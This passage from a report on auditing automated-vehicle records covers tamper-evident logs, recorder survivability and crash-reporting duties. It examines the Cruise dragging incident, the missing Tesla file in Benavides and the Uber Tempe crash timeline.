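| r₃ | 18:42:06.6, brake command | 05bd | e6f0 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 48d2, but the log contains c91e, so the change is obvious. If the forger also replaces c91e with 48d2, the third hash no longer matches. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash in the log.

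A forger with full access to the log can alter a record and recompute the hashes that follow, and the new chain will be consistent. Deleting the end is even easier. Without the third record and its hash, the first two still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that the brake command is missing. Someone outside the company who already holds the original final hash, 05bd, can detect either change because neither altered chain ends with it. *An online algorithm for generating fractal hash chains applied to digital chains* (2007) makes the same point about police evidence. An attacker who has the first element of a trusted chain can fake all the others except the last.

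Bindschaedler and colleagues tested attacks on a hash-chained log of 10,000 records. They edited, deleted or swapped records at ten positions without repairing the later hashes. Checking the chain revealed every swap, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, but missed the edit and the deletion at the last record. They also created ten false histories with valid hashes throughout. No check of the log alone could detect these, but comparing the log with hashes already published elsewhere exposed all ten.

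### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature shows who produced a hash. The recorder signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key cannot sign a rewritten log, but the company can if its staff have a copy of the key.

The signing key should be in a hardware security module, a chip that signs data without releasing the key, so that staff can't copy the key to an office computer and sign a new history there. They might still feed false records to the chip, so it should also number each signature with a counter that only goes up. A second signature for the same stretch of driving would have a higher number than the first.

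Hardware can also provide evidence about the software that writes the log. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes a design in which a protected component measures that software, the component's maker vouches for the measurement, and an independent party checks it. Context, such as who authorised an action, still comes from the operator's log.

Hashing every record and signing every batch costs little. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed a prototype on an ordinary Apple computer, with simulated logs from AI agents:

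| Protection | Median time per record | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain log) | 20 µs | 31 µs |
| Hash chain | 48 µs | 77 µs |
| Hash chain, with records grouped in batches of 100 | 49 µs | 4 ms |
| The same, with a signature for each batch | 48 µs | 30 ms |

The 30 ms covers preparing and signing a blockchain transaction, so a plain signature might take less. A separate writer can do this work so that the driving software doesn't have to wait. At ten records a second, a batch closes every ten seconds, so 30 ms of work per batch would occupy one processor core about 0.3% of the time.

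The prototype took 48 µs per record, so it could process about 20,000 a second, far more than the 130 a second in the benchmark that Solozobov used. The two systems are not directly comparable, and the prototype's records were only about 500 bytes, compared with 22 kB per decision cycle in the earlier budget. But hashing is clearly fast enough for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

The batches use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash, called the root, remains. To prove that one record belongs to a batch of 100, the company needs to supply only that record and seven hashes totaling 224 bytes, so the other 99 records can stay private.

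*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating AI systems, uses this to protect trade secrets. Each organisation publishes its roots continuously but discloses the records only under legal process. A court could then check that a record is authentic without seeing the model behind it. The roots also take little storage, even when kept for years. A car that sent one every ten seconds would produce 92 kB of roots in an eight-hour day.

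Ten seconds is too long for the late stop, however, because the 2.4 seconds from first detection to impact could all fall within a batch whose root had not yet left the car. The car should also send its latest hash as soon as a trigger fires. If a tunnel blocks the signal or the crash has broken the antenna, the signed hash in the protected chip is the only safeguard until someone reaches the car.

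The outside copy need not be with a large organisation. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes logs for smart devices. For a given precision of timing, these logs need only a fixed amount of storage at a trusted third party. Devices can also keep receipts that prove what was in another device's log. For example, a charging station could hold receipts for the logs of cars that use it.

Lorries in Europe already carry a tachograph, which keeps a protected record of driving time. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) sets out how the tachograph's components must authenticate one another and protect the data they exchange. For event data recorders (EDRs) in cars, an EU regulation adds to the UN's technical rules by requiring manufacturers to protect the data against manipulation.

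Courts can also use hashes, signatures and handling records to authenticate electronic evidence. *CUSTOS* links them to the US federal rules for doing so. It also recommends sealing the original and giving investigators duplicates with matching hashes.

### A blockchain or a trusted log-keeper

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers hold and extend under shared rules, so that no single owner can rewrite it. In 2018, researchers proposed several for vehicles. *Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) addresses the problem that if an event data recorder breaks, nobody can restore or verify its data. It distributes accident records among the members of a network, who agree on each event. *Block4Forensic* (2018) proposes a lightweight blockchain for connected cars, partly because no universal standard existed for collecting and examining data from a vehicle's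 devices.

A second copy on any independent server would also solve the problem of a broken recorder. The main advantage of a public blockchain is that the two sides in a dispute don't have to agree in advance on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile when there is no such agreement, but say that two alternatives may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor. One is a transparency log, a public list of hashes that its operator can only add to. The other is a timestamping authority, which signs each hash with the date. Their comparison is theoretical, since they did not build either alternative.

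At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing one root to a blockchain for every 100 records would cost a car with 288,000 records a day about $7 a day on a low-cost network, but almost $20,000 on Ethereum's main network. A company with 1,000 cars could combine all their roots into one and pay a single fee.

For road vehicles, a signed log with an independent holder is usually the better choice, because an approval authority can name the holder before any car goes into service. The main risk is that the holder colludes with the company or loses the data. Sending each root to two unrelated holders, such as the authority and an insurer, would reduce that risk without a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense for cross-border disputes in which neither side accepts the other's authority. In both cases, someone still has to store the records, because without them the root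 proves only that a log existed.

### False entries in a valid log

None of these methods shows that the sensors or the software recorded events correctly. If a badly calibrated radar places the cyclist two metres too far away, the chain preserves the wrong distance. If the software logs a brake command before sending it, and the command never reaches the brakes, the signature on that entry is still valid.

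A hash chain also can't reveal an event that never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system does not guarantee completeness, and they warn against trusting entries written after an attacker takes over the computer. If a company programmed its software to leave out the rejected paths, every hash would still match.

Sequence numbers would show whether the recorder dropped any entries under load. Measuring the running software and comparing the result with an approved build would make the recorder harder to bypass.

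Auditors need evidence from outside the system to test whether the entries are true. For the late stop, they could compare the logged brake command with the brake pressure, tyre marks and video from a nearby shop. Several sources that agree are more convincing than one signed log, provided they don't all depend on the same faulty sensor.

### Power loss, impact and fire

The record also has to survive the crash. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) requires that EDR data remain after a loss of power and be retrievable after impacts as severe as those in the UN's frontal and side crash tests. The file also includes a field that shows whether the recorder finished writing it. Without it, an investigator could mistake a recording cut short by a power loss for a complete one. A hash chain also helps, because the last record with a valid hash marks where the reliable data end.

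Ordinary use can also destroy data. The EDR must have room for at least three events, and new events can overwrite old ones unless the recorder has locked them. It locks an event if an airbag fires or a device that protects pedestrians activates. In a car without an airbag or similar restraint for frontal impacts, a frontal crash that changes the car's speed by more than 25 km/h also locks the event. Even if an EDR recorded a light collision with a cyclist, a few later knocks could erase it.

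Regulation 160 has no fire test. The UN working group discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 but did not resolve the question, according to UNECE's *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the March and May meetings report no decision. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that members have proposed survivability as a topic for the next two rounds of event data recorder rules, the later of which is not due until November 2028.

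Data can also be sent out of the car before it burns, but this works only for small files. Over a mobile connection of 10 megabits a second, sending the 14-second window from the earlier budget would take about 2 seconds as processed data (the object list), 11 minutes as compressed images and 9 hours as raw images. If the battery catches fire, the object list might be sent in time, but the raw images almost certainly would not. Fire-resistant storage is therefore most valuable for the raw data.

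Heat, damp and vibration can damage a recorder long before a crash. The European Commission's tachograph rules cite standard tests for shock, vibration, damp heat and electrical disturbance. The consultation draft of China's recorder standard, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, has separate sections on information security, crash resistance and environmental conditions.

### Acceptance tests

Before a fleet goes into service, the buyer or the authority should test the whole recorder, because parts that work alone can fail together. Testers can start by pressing a contact sensor, braking hard on a test track or feeding in a simulated collision, to check that each trigger makes the recorder save the right window of data.

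Testers can also measure the clock offset in the same runs by placing a small lamp in front of a camera and wiring the lamp to the brake signal. At 30 images a second, a single flash gives the camera's time only to within 33 ms, but many flashes at random moments narrow the error.

The earlier 3/*n* rule for stalls also applies to staged triggers. If all 300 succeed, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a recorder that failed 1% of the time would still have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing every trial. One failure in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. These figures apply only to the conditions tested, so some trials should use a worn storage drive.

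Testers should cut the power at random moments, including during a write and in the first second after a trigger. A second recorder with its own power supply can show what the first one lost. The surviving file should end at a valid hash, and an investigator should be able to see that it is incomplete.

For the tampering test, one team alters some copies of a log and another team checks all the copies without knowing which are genuine. The first team should edit a record in the middle, delete the last few seconds, swap two records, and rewrite a stretch of the log and recompute its hashes. It should also substitute an old log from the same car. The genuine copies show whether the checks raise false alarms, which a company could use as an excuse to dismiss a real one.

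The last test is a retrieval drill, which shows whether investigators can obtain evidence without the manufacturer's help. *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) does not assume that they always can. An investigator from outside the company receives the public documentation and a car with a dead battery. They have to copy the data without changing the original, document each step, verify the hashes and signatures, and work out who was in control, what the car detected and when it braked. The recorder fails the test if they need a password or a decoding tool that only the manufacturer has.

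## Who gets the record, and how soon

An investigator who can decode a recorder also needs the right to read it, and the data must still exist when they get access. In the late stop, the company may learn of the collision within seconds, while the cyclist and the police have to rely on witnesses, nearby cameras and whatever the company gives them.

### Keeping the data

A cyclist with a broken wrist may not speak to a lawyer for weeks. If no trigger fired, the ring buffer will have overwritten the raw camera images long before then.

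In American federal courts, a party has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic data that a party lost because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them. If nobody can restore or replace the data, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may impose the harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable, only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. A company has probably broken no duty if its buffer overwrote the images before anyone knew of a collision, but it is in a much weaker position if it knew its car had hit a cyclist and left the buffer running.

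For cars that can hand control back to a driver, Germany's Road Traffic Act requires deletion of the control record after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The car's keeper must also pass the record to an injured person who needs it for a legal claim. An injured cyclist who sued two years after an accident could therefore still use the record, but only to show whether the driver or the automated system was in control.

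### What American companies must report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The order binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it, 106 at the latest count. It covers crashes on public roads in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting a crash on the grounds that the system handed control to the driver just before impact.

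| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report | Report | Five calendar days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | Five calendar days |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
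| Less damage, if the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, if another vehicle struck the automated one | No report | No report | None |

The late stop falls in the first row because the car struck a cyclist, however minor the injury. The five days start when the company receives notice, which can come from the car, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. An unverified allegation is enough. If the car did not register the contact, the company would have nothing to report unless someone complained. If the cyclist complained on 20 March, the report would be due on 25 March, whatever the date of the crash.

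The monthly deadline gives a company between 15 and 45 days to report a minor crash, depending on when in the month it hears of it. A company that hears of a crash on 1 March has until 15 April, as does one that hears on 31 March.

The 2025 amendment eased the reporting requirements. It abolished a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, introduced the $1,000 threshold and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. It expects 5,425 first reports of ADS crashes a year and allows two hours for each, including one hour of an engineer's time. It also expects companies to update only about 4% of the five-day ADS reports, so most will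 stay as the company wrote them in the first days after the crash.

The 2026 notice was part of NHTSA's request to renew its approval to collect this information. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information unless the White House budget office has approved it. NHTSA's last approval, in March 2023, was for three years, and in May 2026 the agency asked for three more. It had received 14 comments on the plan and changed nothing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most large carmakers in the United States, wanted a filing deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA replied that companies could file early to avoid a weekend. The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give all sides another chance to argue about its scope.

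A report under the order is a form that covers the vehicle's identity, whether the system was engaged, how the vehicle was moving before the crash, the damage, the worst alleged injury and the airbags, and ends with a written narrative. One field describes what data are available, which helps NHTSA decide what to request later, but the form does not include the data. From a report on the late stop, NHTSA would learn that a car had struck a cyclist, but it would learn of the nine cycles before the label "cyclist" only if the company mentioned them in the narrative.

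The order does not cover near misses, because its definition of a crash requires a physical impact. No one has to report a car that passes a school bus with its stop arms out, as happened in Austin, unless someone or something is hit. NHTSA refused to add near misses, saying this would increase the burden. It can still open an inquiry after a complaint or a news story, but that depends on someone having noticed the incident.

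Two commenters wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA answered that verification would delay the reports, that hardware such as a tamper-evident ledger was outside the scope of a reporting order, and that the agency investigates further when necessary. The point about delay is sound for the first notice, where speed matters more than perfection, but not for data that a company could hand over a week later.

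Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single late report would take almost 14 years to reach the cap, so the penalties are a much more serious threat to a company that fails to report many crashes.

### From 16 crashes to a recall

A small number of short reports can reveal a pattern. According to The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving automated systems, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driving software of robotaxi developer Avride on 6 May 2026, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, Texas. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to stop for slow or stationary vehicles, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash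 caused a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment.

NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August, 106 days after the investigation opened. According to the recall notice, the software could make the vehicles change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Avride was to update the whole fleet by the end of August.

Most of these crashes would have looked trivial on their own. The register links the case to one report filed under the standing order, about a collision with an SUV in Austin that damaged property but hurt nobody. The order still covers low-cost crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something, and several of Avride's crashes were of that kind. If NHTSA had required reports only for crashes with injuries, it might have taken much longer to see a pattern.

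Avride responded that its incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to the distance its cars drove. Nobody can use the crash reports to test that claim or to compare crash rates between fleets, because NHTSA does not collect mileage with them. The agency describes the order as an early warning of possible defects, not as a way to compare companies, and it can request mileage once an investigation is open.

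### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, after removing personal information and anything a company claims is confidential. A company may claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. It has to mark the exact words it wants removed from the narrative and justify the request separately.

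Those three fields contain most of what an outside auditor would want. Without them, the public record of the late stop would show the date, the place, a bicycle and an injury, but not which software was driving, whether the company had designed it for dusk, or how the collision happened.

Companies have differed widely in whether they claim confidentiality for their crash narratives. In the files that NHTSA released during 2025, Waymo's narratives typically described how each vehicle had been moving and where they touched. Tesla had claimed confidentiality for the narratives of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, so the files showed a redaction notice instead. NHTSA said in its May 2026 notice that it would keep reviewing such claims to see whether it could release more. Meanwhile, it cannot give the redacted text to anyone outside the federal government, including the states whose roads the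 cars use. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and vehicles, was one of the commenters on the renewal.

Even a published narrative may omit what matters. Two accounts of the late stop could both be true:

- "The vehicle braked for a cyclist who emerged from behind a parked van, and its front corner made contact at low speed."
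- "The vehicle tracked an object for 0.9 seconds before classifying it as a cyclist, and issued a brake command 0.6 seconds later."

Nothing in the order obliges a company to write the second.

The fields that companies do fill in can also be wrong. NHTSA acknowledges that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies classified Level 2 systems as ADS and others classified ADS as Level 2. These errors affect the first question in any audit, which is whether a person or the system was driving.

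Missing reports are harder to find than wrong ones. Consumer Reports, in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, objected that the amended order dropped some reports and did little about companies that fail to file. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints. This works for serious crashes, but a collision like the late stop may leave no police record. NHTSA also lists Consumer Reports (2026) among the participants in the renewal who questioned the order's definitions and the accuracy of the public data.

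### Duties elsewhere

The UN rules of June 2026 give manufacturers a continuous duty to monitor how their vehicles perform after deployment and report on it, according to UN News. The draft sent to governments earlier in the year provided for reports on individual occurrences and periodic reports on the fleet. It separated "significant" from "critical" occurrences, with thresholds that included an injury needing medical attention and a vehicle that had to be towed.

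A periodic report can reveal problems that no single incident would. If a fleet's emergency stops doubled after a software update, each stop might look reasonable on its own, but the report could show the increase. However, the manufacturer does the counting and analysis, so the authority receives the manufacturer's conclusions. The underlying data are available separately, from the recorder.

The drafters are already revising these duties. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission paper of 2 October 2026 with candidate amendments on safety management and in-service reporting. One amendment would require an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as a faulty update that stops hundreds of cars in traffic.

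Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than the American order in two ways. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The Act also creates a new kind of inspector who can enter premises and examine vehicles and records. The inspectors' job is to find ways to reduce risk, not to establish blame. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the scheme's value will depend on regulations and on how many inspectors the government hires.

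California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long required companies that test automated vehicles to report any collision causing injury, death or property damage within ten days. There is no minimum dollar amount for damage, so a scratched bumper counts. Since July 2026, state law has also let police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company has to pass it to the DMV within days. These notices create an official record of incidents without a collision, if an officer sees them.

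| Duty or power | When it applies | Deadline | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US standing order | Crashes above the thresholds | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | The company's summary |
| US defect investigation | When NHTSA demands information | Set in the demand | Whatever NHTSA requests, including raw data |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Significant and critical occurrences; regular review of the fleet | Separate occurrence and periodic reports | The manufacturer's analysis; recorder data on request |
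| British inspectors | When they investigate an incident | Set by the inspectors | Direct access to vehicles and records |
| California collision report | Any injury, death or property damage | Ten days | The company's summary |
| California police notice | A traffic violation that an officer sees | Within days | The officer's account |

The reporting duties with the shortest deadlines therefore produce summaries. An authority gets the raw data only after someone there reads the summary and decides to ask for more, so whoever writes the summary has considerable influence over that decision.

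### What Cruise told its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over. The woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

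Cruise had video of all this, and its managers knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day, Cruise staff met officials from the city, the DMV and NHTSA. They played, or tried to play, a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, leaving the officials to notice it for themselves. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to show the full video, but a poor internet connection had probably kept officials in some of the meetings from seeing all of it.

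The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October, it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers.

The written reports leave less room for dispute. The standing order at the time required one report within a day and another within ten. Cruise filed both with NHTSA without mentioning the dragging in either.

| Authority | Date | Outcome |
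|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports, plus closer supervision |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 fine; Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors deferred the charge |

Cruise's penalties came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that had spent billions. Losing the permits cost the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

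The car's recorder had worked, but officials received a summary and watched a video over a bad connection. Signed logs and synchronised clocks would not have helped them. If Cruise had had to submit the video file and the vehicle's motion data with its ten-day report, anyone at NHTSA who opened them would have seen the car move off again.

### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing beside the SUV. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver was responsible for watching the road, but he was reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator.

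Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and sought the data showing what the car had detected. Tesla told them that it did not have the data. Evidence in the case indicated that the car had assembled a file of video and other data, sent it to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, and then deleted its own copy.

The plaintiffs' experts obtained the car's Autopilot computer and copied its memory. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry that points to it, and the contents remain until new data overwrite them. With help from a hacker known for studying Tesla's software, the experts found the missing crash data. Tesla later acknowledged that a copy had been on its own servers. It denied deliberately hiding the data, and one of its lawyers called its handling of them clumsy.

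On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside.

The jury had other evidence about Autopilot, including how Tesla had marketed it, so we cannot tell how much the recovered file affected the result. But the plaintiffs got the file only because the computer had survived, nobody had overwritten the memory, and they could pay for specialists. The cyclist in the late stop would be worse off, because the company owns the car and would probably have it back on the road that evening, writing new data over the old.

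### The industry's objections

Carmakers have serious reasons to resist wider access. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) set them out in its February comments on the draft UN rules, though it urged the United States to support the rules.

Its first objection was that the draft opened recorder data to "authorized entities" without defining them. The draft did not specify whether an insurer counts or whether a police officer needs a warrant. In the United States, the answer involves state privacy laws and the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The objection is right, and legislators can meet it by naming the entities. The German law described above does this for its control record, which goes to the authorities and to people with a claim arising from an accident.

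In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes data from a vehicle's crash recorder (EDR) the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Others need that person's consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations and emergency medical care. The act was written to protect motorists' privacy, but a robotaxi usually belongs to the company, so the act gives the company control over who sees the data. It does not cover the developer log.

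The Alliance's second concern was that the draft envisaged making some recorder data, including locations, available through the car's entertainment screen. Anyone with access to the car, including an abusive partner or the next owner, could then see where it had been. Investigators don't need the data on the screen, since a port that requires authorisation would supply the same evidence with much less risk. Images raise a similar problem for people outside the car, since 14 seconds of video on a city street may show dozens of faces. An investigator may need to see which way a cyclist was looking, but everyone can be blurred in a published copy.

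On trade secrets, the Alliance argued that safety cases, root-cause analyses and fleet data together would show competitors a company's methods in detail. It asked for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and a limit on disclosure to what an assessment requires. This argument is stronger for some data than for others. A list of objects with positions and speeds reveals little about how the software produced it. The scores of rejected paths reveal more, because a competitor with enough of them could work out how the planner weighs comfort against caution. That is a reason to restrict access to the scores, but a weak reason to withhold them from an inspector bound by secrecy.

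The Alliance also objected to the reporting thresholds. It argued that "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a minor knock to a sensor could leave a car needing a tow. It recommended copying the thresholds in NHTSA's standing order. The order's injury test, a trip to hospital, is clearer. But the order also requires a report when an ADS crash ends in a tow, so adopting it would not solve the towing problem.

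The Alliance's strongest argument for protecting internal safety analyses concerns lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial. The UN rules require companies to write candid analyses of their own failures, and a plaintiff could read those analyses to a jury as admissions. Lawyers would then advise engineers to write less, and the company and its regulator would both learn less from each incident. Benavides shows the danger of extending this protection too far, because the disputed material in that case was the car's own recording.

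### Investigation without blame

Aviation has dealt with this conflict by separating the investigation of an accident's causes from the question of who is to blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international air law, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation. An independent state body runs the investigation and takes custody of the flight recorders. The manufacturer supplies experts, who work under the investigators' direction.

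In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lets the companies involved in an accident join its investigation as parties and contribute technical knowledge, but they may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. Federal law bars the use of the board's reports, including its conclusions about cause, as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Litigants, including bereaved families, can still use the investigators' factual reports and any records they can obtain elsewhere. Pilots accept being recorded in the cockpit because the board may not publish the recordings, although it can release the relevant parts of a transcript.

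Part of this model already covers roads. The NTSB investigated the Austin and Santa Monica incidents, and the ban on using its reports in court applies to road crashes too. Britain's inspectors will work on the same principle. But NHTSA expects more than 5,000 ADS crash reports a year, about half of them serious enough for the five-day deadline, and no board could send a team to each.

Independent custody is easier to provide than independent investigation. A rule could require the company to send a sealed copy of the record to an outside holder after every reportable crash, perhaps within ten days. The holder would open it only for an investigator, a regulator or a court. With the 14-second windows in the earlier budget, 5,425 crashes a year would take up:

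| What the holder keeps | Per crash | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, candidate paths and motion | 3 MB | 16 GB |
| Compressed images | 0.8 GB | 4.3 TB |
| Raw images | 40 GB | 217 TB |

The data in the first row would fit on a memory stick, and the data in the second on a single hard drive. Even the third row is a small amount for an industry whose cars can each produce 83 TB of raw images in a day. NHTSA would still get its first report within five days, so custody would not cause the delay that the agency fears from verification.

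Legislators could protect a company's analysis of a crash differently from the recording of it, as they do in aviation. If a car brakes late and hits a cyclist, the company's analysis of why could be privileged so that engineers can write frankly. The recording would not be privileged, and the cyclist's lawyer could ask a court to order its release.

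## Reconstructing an incident from the record

Once investigators have the right to read a record, they work through it in a fairly fixed order. They secure the data, align the clocks, build a single timeline and compare what the software detected with the physical evidence. They can then replay the software and test whether a different decision would have prevented the harm. Finally, they state what they found and how sure they are.

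One of the most detailed public examples is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A test operator was in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the findings, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software.

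### Securing the data

Investigators first preserve the evidence. They take the car out of service, copy each store of data without altering the original, and note the software version, because a routine update could replace the program that made the decision. They also need the design documents, since a log records what the software did but not the rules it followed.

The evidence in Tempe came from several owners. Uber handed over data and video from the whole trip, including 39 minutes on public roads. The Volvo's control modules held between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact. The police obtained records from the companies that streamed video to the operator's phone.

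The main log came from Uber, the company under investigation, so the NTSB compared the log's motion data with data from the Volvo modules and found the two consistent. This check supports the recorded speeds, but it can't confirm the object labels, which only Uber's system recorded.

### Building one timeline

To combine records whose clocks disagree, investigators find an event that both devices recorded, such as a change in speed, and shift one record's timestamps until the event lines up. How closely the records must match depends on the question. The operator's phone was streaming a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the trip on public roads, so an error of a few seconds would not matter. But she began to turn the steering wheel only 0.02 seconds before the impact, and a small clock error could reverse the apparent order of those two events.

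Investigators can also use a timeline to check what witnesses say. The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the ADS tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data show no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact.

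To show when a driver began to take over, a timeline needs the pedal and steering data as well as the time the system switched off. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 6,206 occasions on which drivers took over from a Level 2 system while keeping their lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. An investigator who treated the switch-off as the driver's first reaction would make those drivers look slower than they were.

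Simple arithmetic can reveal a gap or a wrong timestamp in a log. According to the NTSB, Uber's SUV was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. The distance calculated from the logged speeds over that time is about 249 feet, which is within 3% of the NTSB's figure.

### From first detection to impact

The ADS first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 mph. The table follows the NTSB's timeline from that moment.

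| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | Outside the SUV's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
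| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator turns the wheel, which switches the ADS off |

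The software used an object's earlier positions, or tracking history, to help predict its path, but ignored that history whenever the object's label changed. It then treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and expected one labelled a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane. The woman was walking across the road, but each time her label changed, the software ignored the evidence that she was moving sideways. It did not predict that she would be in the SUV's path until she was partly in it.

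The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its design did not include crossing away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal, so that label alone would not have led it to predict her crossing. It could predict such a crossing only from movement it had observed since the label last changed.

When the system detected the emergency, it began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

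After the pause, the system would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the SUV was still travelling at about 40 mph.

The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the pause worked as Uber had designed it. An audit that only compared the car with its specification would therefore have missed much of what was wrong.

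### Checking the record against the street

The bicycle's tyres left marks on the SUV's bumper, and its rear sprocket scraped the spoiler. From this damage, investigators could tell that the bicycle had been side-on to the SUV and slightly to the right of its centre. This position fits the log, which recorded an object crossing into the SUV's lane from the left.

The video was less reliable. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night could see much more than it showed. In the recordings from the forward-facing cameras, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, so someone with only the video might underestimate how long an attentive driver would have had to react.

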